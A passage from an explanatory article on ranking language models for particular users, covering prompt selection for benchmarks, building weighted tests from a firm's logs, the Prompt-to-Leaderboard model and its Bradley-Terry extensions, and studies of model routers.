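Anyone who picked the benchmark with the higher agreement would throw away the one that this user needs.

An agreement of 90.9% doesn't help much either. If the benchmark separated every pair, that figure would mean about nine disagreements with Arena. For the user in the example, the benchmark could be wrong on as few as 21 pairs if all nine disagreements matched the user's preferences, or as many as 39 if none did. The published figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, so someone would have to test the models on the user's own prompts to find out.

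The same applies to YourBench's perfect correlation with MMLU, which compares one average with another. It shows that the tool can imitate a general exam. But a company that uses it on its own manuals wants a ranking that differs from the general one wherever its needs differ, and the experiment couldn't test whether YourBench produces one.

### Are ordinary prompts too easy?

Defenders of a rubric can reply that most unselected prompts are useless for testing, since any recent model can respond to "hello" or name the capital of Australia (a question in AlpacaEval, another popular benchmark). In support of this, Arena sampled 50 prompts at each score from its rubric and found that GPT-4 beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often as the score rose. Other pairs of models showed a similar trend.

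The statistical point is correct. Suppose A beats B on 70% of the prompts that can tell them apart, and that those prompts make up a share $h$ of the test. On the rest, the answers are equally good. If the judge calls these ties, the number of prompts at which A's expected lead equals the margin of error is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{h \times 0.4^2}$$

where 0.4 is A's lead of 70% to 30% on the prompts that matter. This gives 24 prompts when every prompt is informative and 120 when only a fifth are. If the judge flips a coin instead of declaring ties, $h$ becomes $h^2$ and the test needs 600. At Arena-Hard's size, that would be the difference between a clear result and none.

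But this is an argument for removing prompts on which the models truly tie, which makes the lead easier to see without changing who is ahead. The rubric instead removes stories, which can change who is ahead because one model may write much better stories than another.

Arena's experiment is inconclusive. The pairs it names each compare a stronger model with a weaker one, such as Claude Sonnet with the smaller Claude Haiku. Two leading models with different strengths could still differ a great deal on prompts with low scores. Also, if GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, rates two stories about the same, they may be equally good, or its ratings may not reflect differences a reader would notice.

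Tests can be difficult without being so technical. Lin and colleagues started with a million logged conversations between people and chatbots, and had three language models rate the difficulty of each task. They dropped a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. They then sampled the rest so that the mix of tasks resembled the original logs, and human reviewers removed nonsensical prompts, leaving 1,024. The resulting scores correlated at up to 0.98 with Arena's ratings of top models on hard tasks, against 0.91 for Arena-Hard. As noted above, we can learn little about any one user from correlation with Arena, but this result does show that a test can separate strong models without devoting most of its prompts to code.

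### Drawing a test from a user's own logs

WildBench also offers a good starting point for a personal test, since it takes prompts from real logs and keeps their natural mix. A user can then weight each mistake by how serious it would be, which WildBench does not do.

An accountancy firm might take 3,000 prompts from the past three months, remove confidential details and sort the prompts by type. If half are client emails, 30% are spreadsheet formulas, 15% are document summaries and 5% are questions about tax rules, a random sample of 200 in these proportions would contain 100 emails, 60 formulas, 30 summaries and 10 tax questions. The firm shouldn't merge similar requests before working out the proportions, because repetition shows what its staff do most.

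Next, the firm estimates how serious a bad answer would be for each type of prompt. A clumsy email takes a minute to fix, so emails get a weight of 1. Formulas and summaries get 2, and tax advice gets 10. The firm multiplies each type's share of use by its weight, then divides by the sum of these products to get that type's share of the final score. Tax questions are 5% of use but make up 26% of the score.

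This leaves a quarter of the result resting on ten prompts. The usual way to express the problem is the effective number of prompts,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of prompt $i$. With these weights, the 200 prompts are worth only about 99 equally weighted ones. The remedy is cheap. The firm draws 30 more tax questions and cuts the weight of each tax question from 10 to 2.5, which keeps their total weight the same. The test then has 230 prompts, worth about 203.

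| Type of prompt | Share of use | Cost of a bad answer | Share of score | Prompts in test | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client emails | 50% | 1 | 26% | 100 | 45% |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 30% | 2 | 32% | 60 | 55% |
| Document summaries | 15% | 2 | 16% | 30 | 50% |
| Tax rules | 5% | 10 | 26% | 40 | 80% |

A's win rate is 50.5% when the prompts are weighted by use alone, so the two models are about level. It rises to 58%, give or take about seven points, when the prompts are also weighted by stakes, which gives the firm some reason to choose A. But the stakes are guesses, so the firm should repeat the calculation with tax mistakes weighted at five instead of ten. A's win rate then falls to about 55%, which is within the margin of error of an even split, so the firm would need more prompts or more confidence in its estimate.

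Staff can compare the answers without seeing the models' names, or an LLM judge can do it if the staff check a sample of its verdicts. If the firm drops prompts that prove too easy, it should still record them as ties. Otherwise A's lead will look larger than the difference staff would notice in daily work.

Finally, the firm should draw twice as many prompts as it needs and set half aside before testing anything. Choosing the best of several models or versions of the instructions inflates the winner's score, just as picking a model's best category does. Here the best of five equally good options would look about four points better than it is. Running the winner once on the unused half gives a fair score. Keeping those prompts private also helps, since a model trained on them would have an advantage. For this reason, Lin and colleagues arranged for WildBench's tasks to stay out of the public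 release of the conversations.

Logs contain only the prompts people sent to the old model. Staff who found it bad at tax questions may have stopped asking them, and no sampling method can recover prompts that were never sent. The firm can ask its staff which tasks they gave up on and add some of those by hand.

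## Prompt-to-Leaderboard: predicting a ranking from a single prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L), developed by Frick and colleagues, is a language model that takes a prompt and outputs a coefficient for each model it ranks, before any of those models has written an answer. Unlike a test drawn from a firm's own logs, it does not require someone to collect and judge every model's answers. It can rank the models differently for a request for a database query than for a request for a wedding speech. P2L learned from votes on Arena, so each ranking predicts how Arena's voters would judge the models' answers to that prompt.

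### Coefficients that depend on the prompt

P2L keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each model's fixed coefficient with a function of the prompt. If $z$ is the prompt and $\theta(z)_A$ is model A's coefficient on it, then

$$P(B \text{ beats } A \mid z) = \sigma\big(\theta(z)_B - \theta(z)_A\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the coefficients for a Python question are 0.2 for model A and 1.2 for model B, then B has a 73% chance of winning a vote on it. A might have the higher coefficient when the prompt asks for a poem.

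To find the function, Frick and colleagues minimise the average cross-entropy loss over $n$ past votes:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance that model B wins battle $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if B won and 0 if it lost. The loss is 0.11 if the forecast gave the eventual winner a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence heavily, and over many similar battles the forecast with the lowest average loss is the true win rate.

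If $\theta(z)$ is the same for every prompt, this loss is the ordinary negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood divided by $n$. Minimising it gives the global leaderboard (leaving aside Arena's extra weighting of pairs). If the coefficients can differ between categories but not within them, the sum splits into a separate sum for each category, giving one leaderboard per category. P2L lets the coefficients vary with the wording of each prompt.

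P2L can't predict a ranking by fitting each prompt separately. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that each Arena prompt receives only one vote. The best fit to a single vote puts the winner infinitely far ahead of the loser and leaves every other model's position undetermined. P2L therefore has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others.

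### Training

Frick and colleagues start with an ordinary language model. Its last layer normally turns an internal summary of the text so far into one score for each word or word fragment that could come next. They replace that layer with one that has $M$ outputs, one for each ranked model. If $h(z)$ is the internal summary of the prompt, which is a long list of numbers, then model $m$'s coefficient is

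$$\theta(z)_m = w_m \cdot h(z) + b_m$$

where $w_m$ is a list of weights and $b_m$ a constant. Training adjusts these weights along with the network that produces $h(z)$. If B won a battle on a Python question, for example, training raises B's coefficient on that question and lowers A's. Prompts with similar summaries have similar coefficients, so B also gains on related questions.

The largest training run used 1.5 million votes covering 130 models, and used each vote only once. With repeated passes, a large network could memorise the results of individual battles instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The base models ranged from 135 million to seven billion parameters, which is small for a language model. They would answer many of the prompts poorly, but P2L only has to recognise the kind of request and which models tend to win on it.

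LMArena's instructions for the code, *Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L)*, show that P2L receives only the user's side of a conversation. If someone's second message is "make it shorter", P2L receives both of the user's messages but not the answer that was too long. The coefficients are also specific to the settings used on Arena. LMArena recommends running each model with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and degree of randomness, because P2L learned from answers produced that way.

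### Ties and bad answers

The plain Bradley-Terry model allows only a win or a loss. But 17% of the 128,317 English-language battles that Fradkin and colleagues analysed ended in a tie, and another 15% ended in a vote that both answers were bad. Frick and colleagues built two extensions to use these votes.

The first is the Rao-Kupper model, which adds a number $\eta \ge 1$ that controls how common ties are. Writing $\varphi_A$ for $e^{\theta(z)_A}$,

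$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \eta\,\varphi_B}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{\varphi_B}{\varphi_B + \eta\,\varphi_A}$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\eta = 1$ there are no ties. Two equal models tie 20% of the time when $\eta$ is 1.5 and half the time when it is 3. P2L predicts $\eta$ from the prompt as well, so it can expect more ties on a question with one short correct answer.

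This model still has no fixed zero, so a coefficient of 2 could go with excellent answers on one prompt and useless ones on another. The second extension uses the "both bad" votes to fix this. It adds an imagined bad model to every battle and sets that model's coefficient at zero, which makes its $\varphi$ equal to 1:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \eta\,\varphi_B + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi_A + \varphi_B}$$

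B's chance of winning has the same form as A's, and the chance of a tie is again the remainder. A "both bad" vote counts as a win for the imagined model. In the table, A is one unit ahead of B on both prompts and $\eta$ is 1.5.

| Prompt | A's coefficient | B's coefficient | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 2 | 1 | 59% | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| Harder | −1 | −2 | 23% | 8% | 2% | 67% |

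The plain Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 73% chance of winning on both prompts, so it doesn't distinguish between them. With the imagined model included, the scores also show that A's answer to the harder prompt will probably disappoint. LMArena describes zero as the threshold for a "usable" answer. That threshold depends on the voters, who may become harder to please as models improve. When training its own preference models, Arena found that users' idea of a good response changes over time.

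### Predicting new votes

Frick and colleagues tested P2L on 41,507 held-out battles between 34 models. They compared its forecasts with those of a constant predictor, which makes the same forecast for every battle, and of the global ranking, which takes account of the two models but ignores the prompt. P2L had a lower loss than either. The drop in loss from the global ranking to P2L was several times the drop from the constant predictor to the global ranking.

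The programmer's two models show how this can happen. Coding again makes up a fifth of all prompts, and the last row of the table uses A's true win rates.

| Forecast that A wins | Information used | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | None | 0.693 |
| 46% every time | Overall record of the two models | 0.690 |
| 70% on coding, 40% on writing | Record on each type of prompt | 0.661 |

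Adding the type of prompt helps about nine times as much as adding the overall record did, mostly because the models are nearly level overall, so their record is almost useless for prediction. If one model were much weaker, the overall record would account for most of the improvement. The "several times" in the real test likewise depends on how closely matched the 34 models were. A large ratio also doesn't mean that P2L can predict individual votes with much confidence. In the example, even perfect knowledge of the win rates cuts the loss by only 5%.

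A lower loss doesn't always mean a better ranking. A version of P2L that models ties can reduce its loss by recognising prompts on which people often declare a tie, without ranking the models any better.

Even where the ranking improves, it may reflect voters' tastes as well as the models' abilities. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, for a user with average tastes, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise identical one 60% of the time on an average prompt, and 66% on some kinds of prompt. A model that writes longer answers would rise in P2L's ranking on those prompts without being more accurate.

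P2L's forecasts improved with more votes and with larger base models. Frick and colleagues report that the improvement follows a power law, as it does for language models in general. In a power law, each doubling of the data removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error. If that fraction were 10%, ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much data, would remove 65% of the avoidable error. By November 2026, Arena's text ranking had about six times as many votes as the largest P2L run used, which is between two and three doublings.

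### Sharing evidence between similar prompts

SQL makes up 0.6% of prompts, or about 9,000 of P2L's 1.5 million training votes. A category filter for SQL would use only those votes. P2L can also learn from votes on spreadsheet formulas or data analysis in Python, to the extent that models that do well on SQL also do well on those tasks. It can also rank models for a prompt that fits no category or several, such as a request to turn a contract clause into a Python check.

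This sharing reduces noise but can introduce bias. Suppose A and B have met in 100 battles about joining database tables and 2,000 about other SQL tasks. A wins 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. The 100 relevant battles alone give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Pooling all 2,100 cuts the margin to about two points, but the estimate becomes 50.5%, which hides almost all of A's real advantage on joins.

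P2L can learn to treat joins differently from other prompts, because bad forecasts on joins raise its training loss. But that loss is averaged over 1.5 million votes, so 100 votes on joins barely affect it. P2L is therefore most likely to be wrong about rare tasks with unusual rankings, which are also the tasks where a global leaderboard is least useful.

P2L also gives no margin of error for its coefficients. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, which describes prompts by ten tags, shows how much this could matter. It ranked ten models on prompts with a single tag and found a clear leader, Grok-4, for only one of the ten tags, specificity. Qwen-Max came first on code, but its 95% interval ran from first to fourth. A separate analysis of five older models could not tell any of them apart on prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, or roughly 800 words.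 P2L had about ten times as many votes as the study of tags, but it ranks 130 models and makes much finer distinctions between prompts, so many of the places in its rankings must be close to guesses.

### How P2L differs from a reward model

A reward model, such as the one behind Arena's AutoEval, scores actual answers. AutoEval has a new model answer prompts from real battles. The reward model scores each answer and an existing one, and the difference between the two scores becomes a predicted vote. Ranking 130 models on one prompt this way would require generating 130 answers, whereas P2L ranks them all in one step without any. However, a reward model can penalise an answer for a bug in its code, while P2L can only predict that a certain model usually writes good code.

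This matters because the same model can give a good answer to a prompt one minute and a poor one the next. Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each. They scored the answers with a statistical model of the average user's preferences, which they had estimated from Arena votes. Repeated answers from one model to one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.56 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The models' lasting advantages and disadvantages on particular prompts, which are what P2L tries to predict, had a standard deviation of 0.54. The share of the combined variation that comes from lasting differences is

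$$\frac{0.54^2}{0.54^2 + 0.56^2} = 0.48$$

so a bit more than half of it is luck in the particular answer.

Fradkin and colleagues simulated choosing among ten models, either after seeing their answers or from the prompt alone. Picking the best of the ten answers for an average user won 54% of the time against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the set. Picking a model from the prompt alone won only 50%, no better than chance. This result is discouraging for P2L's approach but doesn't test P2L itself, because the prompt-only method learned from a panel of about 4,900 prompts, far less data than P2L's 1.5 million votes. When Fradkin and colleagues instead picked the model with the best average over four answers to the same prompt, they recovered 47% of the gain from seeing the final answers. Some of that gain is therefore predictable in advance, and a better prompt-only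 method could capture part of it.

Much of the benefit of scoring answers comes from having several to choose from, even if one model wrote them all. Picking the best of ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone won 56% of the time, slightly more than picking from ten different models. A reward model is the better tool for someone who wants the best possible answer to the current prompt and can accept the extra cost and delay. A leaderboard should describe what a model usually does, so P2L loses little by ignoring individual answers. Frick and colleagues also use P2L's coefficients to combine rankings over many prompts and to route prompts to models.

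### New models need votes and retraining

P2L has one output for each model on a fixed list, so it can't rank a model released after training. To add a new model, the developers have to collect votes on it across many kinds of prompt, add an output, and train P2L again. *LLMRank* (2025), a study of routers, notes that existing methods often require retraining the entire router when new models appear. Arena has since built a router called Max from more than five million votes, but it also covers only the models available when Arena last trained it.

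A reward model can score a new model's answers straight away. Arena trained one on votes cast up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later, which takes under an hour. Its scores had a correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes. This is good evidence that the method works for a new model's overall score, but the comparison didn't cover rankings for single prompts.

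*ModelLens* (2026) tries to predict how unseen models will perform from a table of past results on 2,967 datasets, and it beat the other methods in the paper's tests. However, it predicts performance on whole datasets, whereas P2L must predict how people will vote on a particular prompt.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

For each prompt, P2L gives every model a single number, so if it predicts that A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it must also predict that A usually beats C. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when preferences are non-transitive, as when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

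P2L can reproduce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when they come from mixing different kinds of prompt. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt, with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and each model's coefficient is one unit higher than the next model's. A beats B 73% of the time on the first and third kinds and 12% on the second, for an average of 53%. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A 53% of the time. No global ranking can reproduce this cycle, but P2L can, by giving each kind of prompt its own coefficients.

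Now suppose that the three rankings belong to three groups of people who all send the same prompt. The overall win rates stay the same, but P2L has no information about who is voting. Its best fit rates the models as equal, with each model having a 50% chance of winning in any pair, even though every voter has a clear favourite.

There is some evidence of circular patterns in real votes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models, then simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it to see how much circularity chance alone would produce. The results were consistent with the paper's theory that people with limited attention make inconsistent comparisons, but didn't establish that attention was the cause. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites work on limited attention as showing that Arena votes break the rule of one score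 per model. But the test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* pooled votes from different prompts, so some or all of the circularity could be the kind that P2L can handle.

### Checking a single ranking

Arena's data has only one vote per prompt, so it can't be used to check P2L's ranking for a particular prompt. That would require many people to vote on the same prompt, with fresh answers each time to average out chance variation. By the earlier approximation, a margin of ±30 points takes about 510 battles per model. Each battle involves two models, so ranking 130 models would take roughly 33,000 votes on a single prompt.

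The test on 41,507 battles checks P2L's forecasts in aggregate, much as you would check forecasts of a 70% chance of rain over many days, by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of them. P2L's forecasts can therefore be accurate on average while its ranking for a given prompt is badly wrong. Two versions of P2L could even have the same average loss and recommend different models for the same request.

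Checking only the top few models is much more practical than validating the whole ranking. A user with an important recurring prompt could run it several times on the two or three models P2L ranks highest and compare the answers with the model names hidden. This would test the part of the ranking that the user is about to rely on.

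## Prompt-to-Leaderboard in use: rankings for a prompt history and tests in model routing

Someone choosing one model for a year's work needs a single ranking that covers all their prompts. P2L can produce one from past prompts alone. It predicts every model's coefficient on each prompt in the user's history, and a short calculation combines the predictions into a ranking. A company can do the same with its staff's prompts. Frick and colleagues also use the predictions to route each prompt to a model as it arrives. Routing is easier to test than these rankings because a router can enter Arena's battles as if it were an ordinary model.

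### Combining many rankings into one

For a history of $n$ prompts, the first step is to average the predicted win rate for each pair of models:

$$\bar{W}_{AB} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(\theta(z_i)_A - \theta(z_i)_B\big)$$

The second is to fit one ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these averages, as if they were the results of real battles:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{A \ne B} \bar{W}_{AB} \log \sigma(\xi_A - \xi_B)$$

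Averaging the coefficients themselves can put the wrong model first, though it would be simpler. Suppose that in a history of four prompts, model A's coefficient is 3 higher than model B's on one prompt and 0.9 lower on each of the other three.

| Prompt | A's lead in coefficient | A's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | 95.3% |
| 2 | −0.9 | 28.9% |
| 3 | −0.9 | 28.9% |
| 4 | −0.9 | 28.9% |
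| **Average** | **+0.075** | **45.5%** |

A has the higher average coefficient, but voters should prefer B's answers more often. This can happen because a win rate can't go above 100%. If A's lead on the first prompt grew from 3 to 6, its win rate there would rise only from 95.3% to 99.8%, which would bring its average win rate to 46.6%. Its average lead in coefficient would rise to 0.825, which would wrongly imply that A wins 70% of the time.

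A weak third model can change the order of the top two in the combined ranking, because a Bradley-Terry fit that counts every pair equally orders models by their total predicted wins against all the others on the list. If a model C is added that trails A by 1.5 on the first prompt and by 4 on the others, A beats C 94% of the time on average, while B, which is poor on the first prompt, beats C only 79% of the time. A's total is 0.455 + 0.941 = 1.396 and B's is 0.545 + 0.790 = 1.335, so A ranks first even though B would win more of their direct battles. For a user choosing between two models, the average win rate for that pair is therefore a better guide than the combined ranking.

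Frick and colleagues tested the method on Chinese-language prompts and on mathematics prompts, and found that 100 to 250 prompts brought the error close to the best attainable. That is a modest number for a regular user, and the method requires no new votes. Sampling theory suggests a similar number. If a longer history had the same mix as the four prompts above, A's average win rate would have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 3.6 with 250. B's advantage, 4.5 points above an even split, would be clear only with the larger sample. These margins cover only the choice of prompts, not mistakes in P2L's predictions, which more prompts of the same kind won't correct.

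A developer can use the same predictions to compare two models by topic, sorting a set of prompts into topics and averaging the predicted win rate within each. This might show that a new version of a model beats the old one on programming but loses to it on role play, which a single overall score would hide. With many topics, some large differences will appear by chance, so a surprising difference is a reason to collect votes on that topic.

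### Choosing a model for each prompt

A router that ignores cost has an easy job once it has the coefficients. It sends each prompt to the model with the highest one, since that model has the best chance against every opponent. With a cost limit, the choice is less obvious. Frick and colleagues' routing theorem gives the answer as a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. For a prompt $z$,

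$$\max_{\pi} \sum_a \pi_a \sum_b q_b\, W_{ab}(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi_a c_a \le C, \quad \sum_a \pi_a = 1, \quad \pi_a \ge 0$$

Here $\pi_a$ is the chance that the router picks model $a$, $c_a$ is that model's cost, $C$ is the limit on expected cost, $q_b$ is how often the opponent is model $b$, and $W_{ab}(z)$ is the predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ on this prompt. The best router picks models at random, in the proportions that give the highest expected win rate while keeping expected cost within $C$. It also has the highest Bradley-Terry score against these opponents, because the score always rises with win rate when the opponents are fixed.

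Suppose three models cost 1, 4 and 10 cents per answer and would win 40%, 55% and 60% of battles on a certain prompt. If the average cost can't exceed 5 cents per answer, the best router uses the 4-cent model five times in six and the 10-cent model the rest of the time, and wins 55.8% of battles. With a single budget, there is always a best mix that uses at most two models.

A router wins more battles with a budget shared across prompts than with the same average limit applied to each prompt. For example, a 1-cent model and a 10-cent model might win 50% and 52% of battles on an easy prompt, and 20% and 60% on a hard one. If the expected cost of each prompt is limited to 5.5 cents, the router picks each model half the time and wins 45.5% on average. If it can spend 11 cents across the two prompts, it sends the easy one to the cheap model and the hard one to the expensive model, and wins 55%.

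The theorem guarantees the best router only if the predicted win rates are correct. P2L's 130 coefficients are uncertain, so the highest will often belong to a model that P2L overrates. A model's score in its best category tends to be too high for the same reason.

### The live test of January 2025

Frick and colleagues entered their routers in Arena's battles in January 2025 and collected 8,616 votes. The best router took first place on the leaderboard with a score of 1,389, against 1,364 for the best single model. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of battles. The gap was larger, at 51 points, when they compared worst-category scores. One would hope for this, since a router can send a prompt to another model when its usual choice is weak.

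The winning router used the version of P2L with 1.5 billion parameters, although larger versions forecast votes better. This result is unexplained, but chance is a plausible cause. If four versions had shared the battles equally, each would have had about 2,150 battles and a margin of error of about ±15 points. Picking the best of four equally good routers would then inflate the winner's score by about eight points. That could change the order of the versions but would not explain the whole lead over the best single model.

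Under cost limits, the routers also scored higher than single models of similar cost. Frick and colleagues also ran them on LiveBench, whose questions have answers that a program can check. This is a useful test for a system trained only on votes, since people can vote for a wrong answer that reads well. Later benchmarks test this more thoroughly by comparing many routers on the same questions.

All of these scores were measured with a pool of models from early 2025. They show that a router could beat every model available to it then, but they are weak evidence of how much a router would gain with today's models.

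### What Arena has built since

Arena's router Max, launched in February 2026, does the same job. Arena tested it in battles under a code name, and it scored 1,500, ranking first overall and in every major category, including coding, mathematics and Expert. A second version, which also considers response time, scored 1,495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. The five-point difference between the versions amounts to less than one percentage point of win rate, so most users would happily accept it for faster answers. Arena made the faster kind of router the default in its ordinary chats.

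Frick now works on Max. In Arena's monthly round-up *March 2026* (2026), he and Derry Xu defend routing against the objection that the leading models are now good at everything. They argue that the gaps between models are finer-grained than the overall leaderboards suggest.

Arena's *Multimodal Max* gives some idea of how large those gaps are. By May 2026, Max also handled search, images and web development. It ranked first among the models it could choose from in every field except two kinds of image editing, where it came second but was faster than the leader. On questions about images, it sent 62% of prompts to one OpenAI model and gained 12 points by sending the other 38% elsewhere. If that gain is measured against using the OpenAI model every time, Max would win about 51.7% of battles against it overall. The two would be evenly matched whenever Max picks that model, so Max must win about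 54.5% of the battles where it picks another. Voters would therefore prefer the OpenAI model's answer in nearly half of those battles.

Saving time and money may therefore be the stronger reason to route. In October 2026, Arena released a version of Max for agents and reported that it matched the performance of the leading models at 37% lower cost.

The developer tested its own product on the kind of vote that the product was trained to predict. The battles are a fair test of whether Arena's users like Max's answers, but they don't measure whether routers choose models that are more often right.

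### Independent tests of routers

*RouterArena* (October 2025) noted that users now had to choose between routers as well as models, and that no open platform compared academic routers with commercial ones. Several large comparisons have appeared since, most with discouraging results.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routers with 33 models on 21 datasets. In one part of the study, the routers chose among 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the average scores:

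| How the model for each question is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| RouterDC, the weakest router | 61.3% |
| The best single model every time | 68.0% |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Any model that got the question right, picked in hindsight | 91.6% |

The best router gained about four percentage points over the best single model but did slightly worse than a rule that needs only the name of the dataset. That rule is close to a category leaderboard. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of what routers learn is a coarse division into subjects such as mathematics and code. If so, a good set of category rankings could provide most of the benefit, at least for questions with right answers.

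In the study's tests with large commercial models, the best router improved accuracy by up to 4% over always using GPT-5, or cut costs by up to 31.7% at the same accuracy. Several other routers failed to beat GPT-5. The commercial service OpenRouter scored 24.7% lower, but it chose from its own pool of models, which the researchers couldn't change, so its routing may not fully explain the gap.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, including P2L retrained to predict which models answer correctly instead of which ones win votes. P2L averaged 76.50%, compared with 77.01% for the best method and 76.95% for k-nearest neighbours, a very simple method that finds the past prompts most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. The comparison did not test the version of P2L that learned from 1.5 million votes,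 but the results give no sign that P2L's approach works better than much simpler ones.

Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect router, which always picks a model with the best available answer. No router could close all of such a gap, because with enough models one may get a question right by luck. Lu and colleagues tested how much luck mattered by sampling ten answers from each of nine models and counting a model as correct only if most of its answers were correct. About 93% of the gap remained, so luck in single answers explains little of it.

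The routers struggled mainly with hard questions, which only a few models answered correctly. The right model for these questions varied widely across the pool, but the routers kept picking the models that were strongest overall. Hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark and accounted for more than half of the gap on all five.

Leading routers could choose different models for as many as 70% of questions and still have nearly the same accuracy, because they were right about equally often on the questions where they disagreed. As with P2L's vote forecasts, good average results can hide errors on particular prompts.

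Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger language model to read them, and trained the whole network together, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 percentage points on average across eight methods, including P2L. K-nearest neighbours caught up with the eight methods' average using just the extra data and larger reader, without the joint training. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers need to see part of a model's attempt before choosing. This fits Fradkin and colleagues' finding that choosing from finished answers works better than choosing from the prompt.

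*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that many routers ignore how hard a prompt is and spread prompts over too many models, and it partly blames the usual evaluation measures, which reward some of this behaviour. It found that sending harder prompts to stronger models gets close to the best accuracy this approach can reach with only three models, and in most cases just two. Such a router needs far less than a ranking of 130 models for every prompt.

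*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. With a pool of 18 models and tasks that included long conversations, images and video, learned routers scored 14.6% higher than the strongest fixed choice. The largest model in that pool was the most expensive but performed only moderately well, and smaller models often succeeded where it failed. But even a perfect router can add little if one model is best at nearly everything, or if several models tie on most prompts. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether routing could improve results for a given set of models and prompts before comparing routers. It also found that common improvements, such as more elaborate prediction methods, didn't reliably beat the best single model on every dataset.

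A company can easily check this by running a few hundred of its own prompts through three or four models and seeing how often the overall winner gives a worse answer than one of the others. If this is rare, a single model will do.

Most of these benchmarks use questions with known answers, so they aren't a conclusive test of how well P2L predicts preferences. A router can win votes by sending a request for a toast to a model with a warm style and a request for a summary to a terse one, but matching style to the request doesn't raise its score on questions with known answers.

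### A user's prompts and a user's tastes

P2L adapts to what a user asks, but not to what that user likes. For a given history, the combined ranking estimates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{a voter prefers A to B} \mid z_i)$$

where the voter is someone from the Arena crowd. The user needs the same average with their own preference in place of the voter's. Only the prompts $z_i$ in the formula come from the user.

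Suppose three quarters of the people who send a certain kind of prompt like thorough answers and choose model A over model B 70% of the time. The other quarter like short answers and choose A only 20% of the time. A's overall win rate is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 20% = 57.5%, so P2L recommends A to all of them, even though people in the minority prefer B's answer four times out of five. If someone in the minority supplied 1,000 prompts instead of 100, the recommendation of A would only get stronger, because P2L's estimate would settle on the crowd's 57.5% rather than that person's 20%.

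This is less of a problem when the prompts show the user's taste. If someone writes "answer in two sentences" every time, P2L can favour models that follow that instruction. Wording may also hint at preferences, since people who write terse technical prompts may tend to like terse answers. P2L then predicts the votes of people who write in a similar way, whose preferences may be closer to this user's than those of voters overall. But many preferences don't show in a prompt. Two doctors can type the same question about a drug, one wanting a plain recommendation and the other a list of studies, and P2L will give them identical rankings.

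The main tests of P2L would not have detected this failure. The aggregation test used Chinese and mathematics, categories with votes from many people, so it shows that P2L can reproduce a crowd's ranking from a sample of the crowd's prompts. The live test measured whether routers pleased Arena's users on average. To test a personalised ranking, researchers would have to check whether a ranking based on one person's history predicts that person's held-out votes better than the ranking for everyone does.

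Arena's public votes are poorly suited to training a system to adapt to individual users because, as Feng and colleagues note, they record a population's preferences but lack a lasting record of each user. To test personal routing, Feng and colleagues attached invented personas to prompts and had an LLM judge score the answers as each persona would. They also collected real human preferences. A router with information about the user came first in both tests, but the benefit appeared only when the router modelled the user well. The winning design differed between the two tests, so results with invented personas are a poor guide to which design will suit real users.

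Users can check for themselves whether their taste differs strongly from the crowd's. In the example, 20 blind comparisons of A and B would give A about 11 or 12 wins if the user shared the crowd's taste, and about four if the user belonged to the minority. Smaller differences would need more comparisons, roughly 170 to distinguish a user who is indifferent between the models from one who agrees with the crowd's 57.5%.

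### The privacy cost of a prompt history

Ranking models for a prompt history requires someone to share that history. A few hundred work prompts can contain clients' names, unreleased code, salaries and questions about an employee's illness. Removing names helps, but a detailed description of a lawsuit or a merger may still identify the parties.

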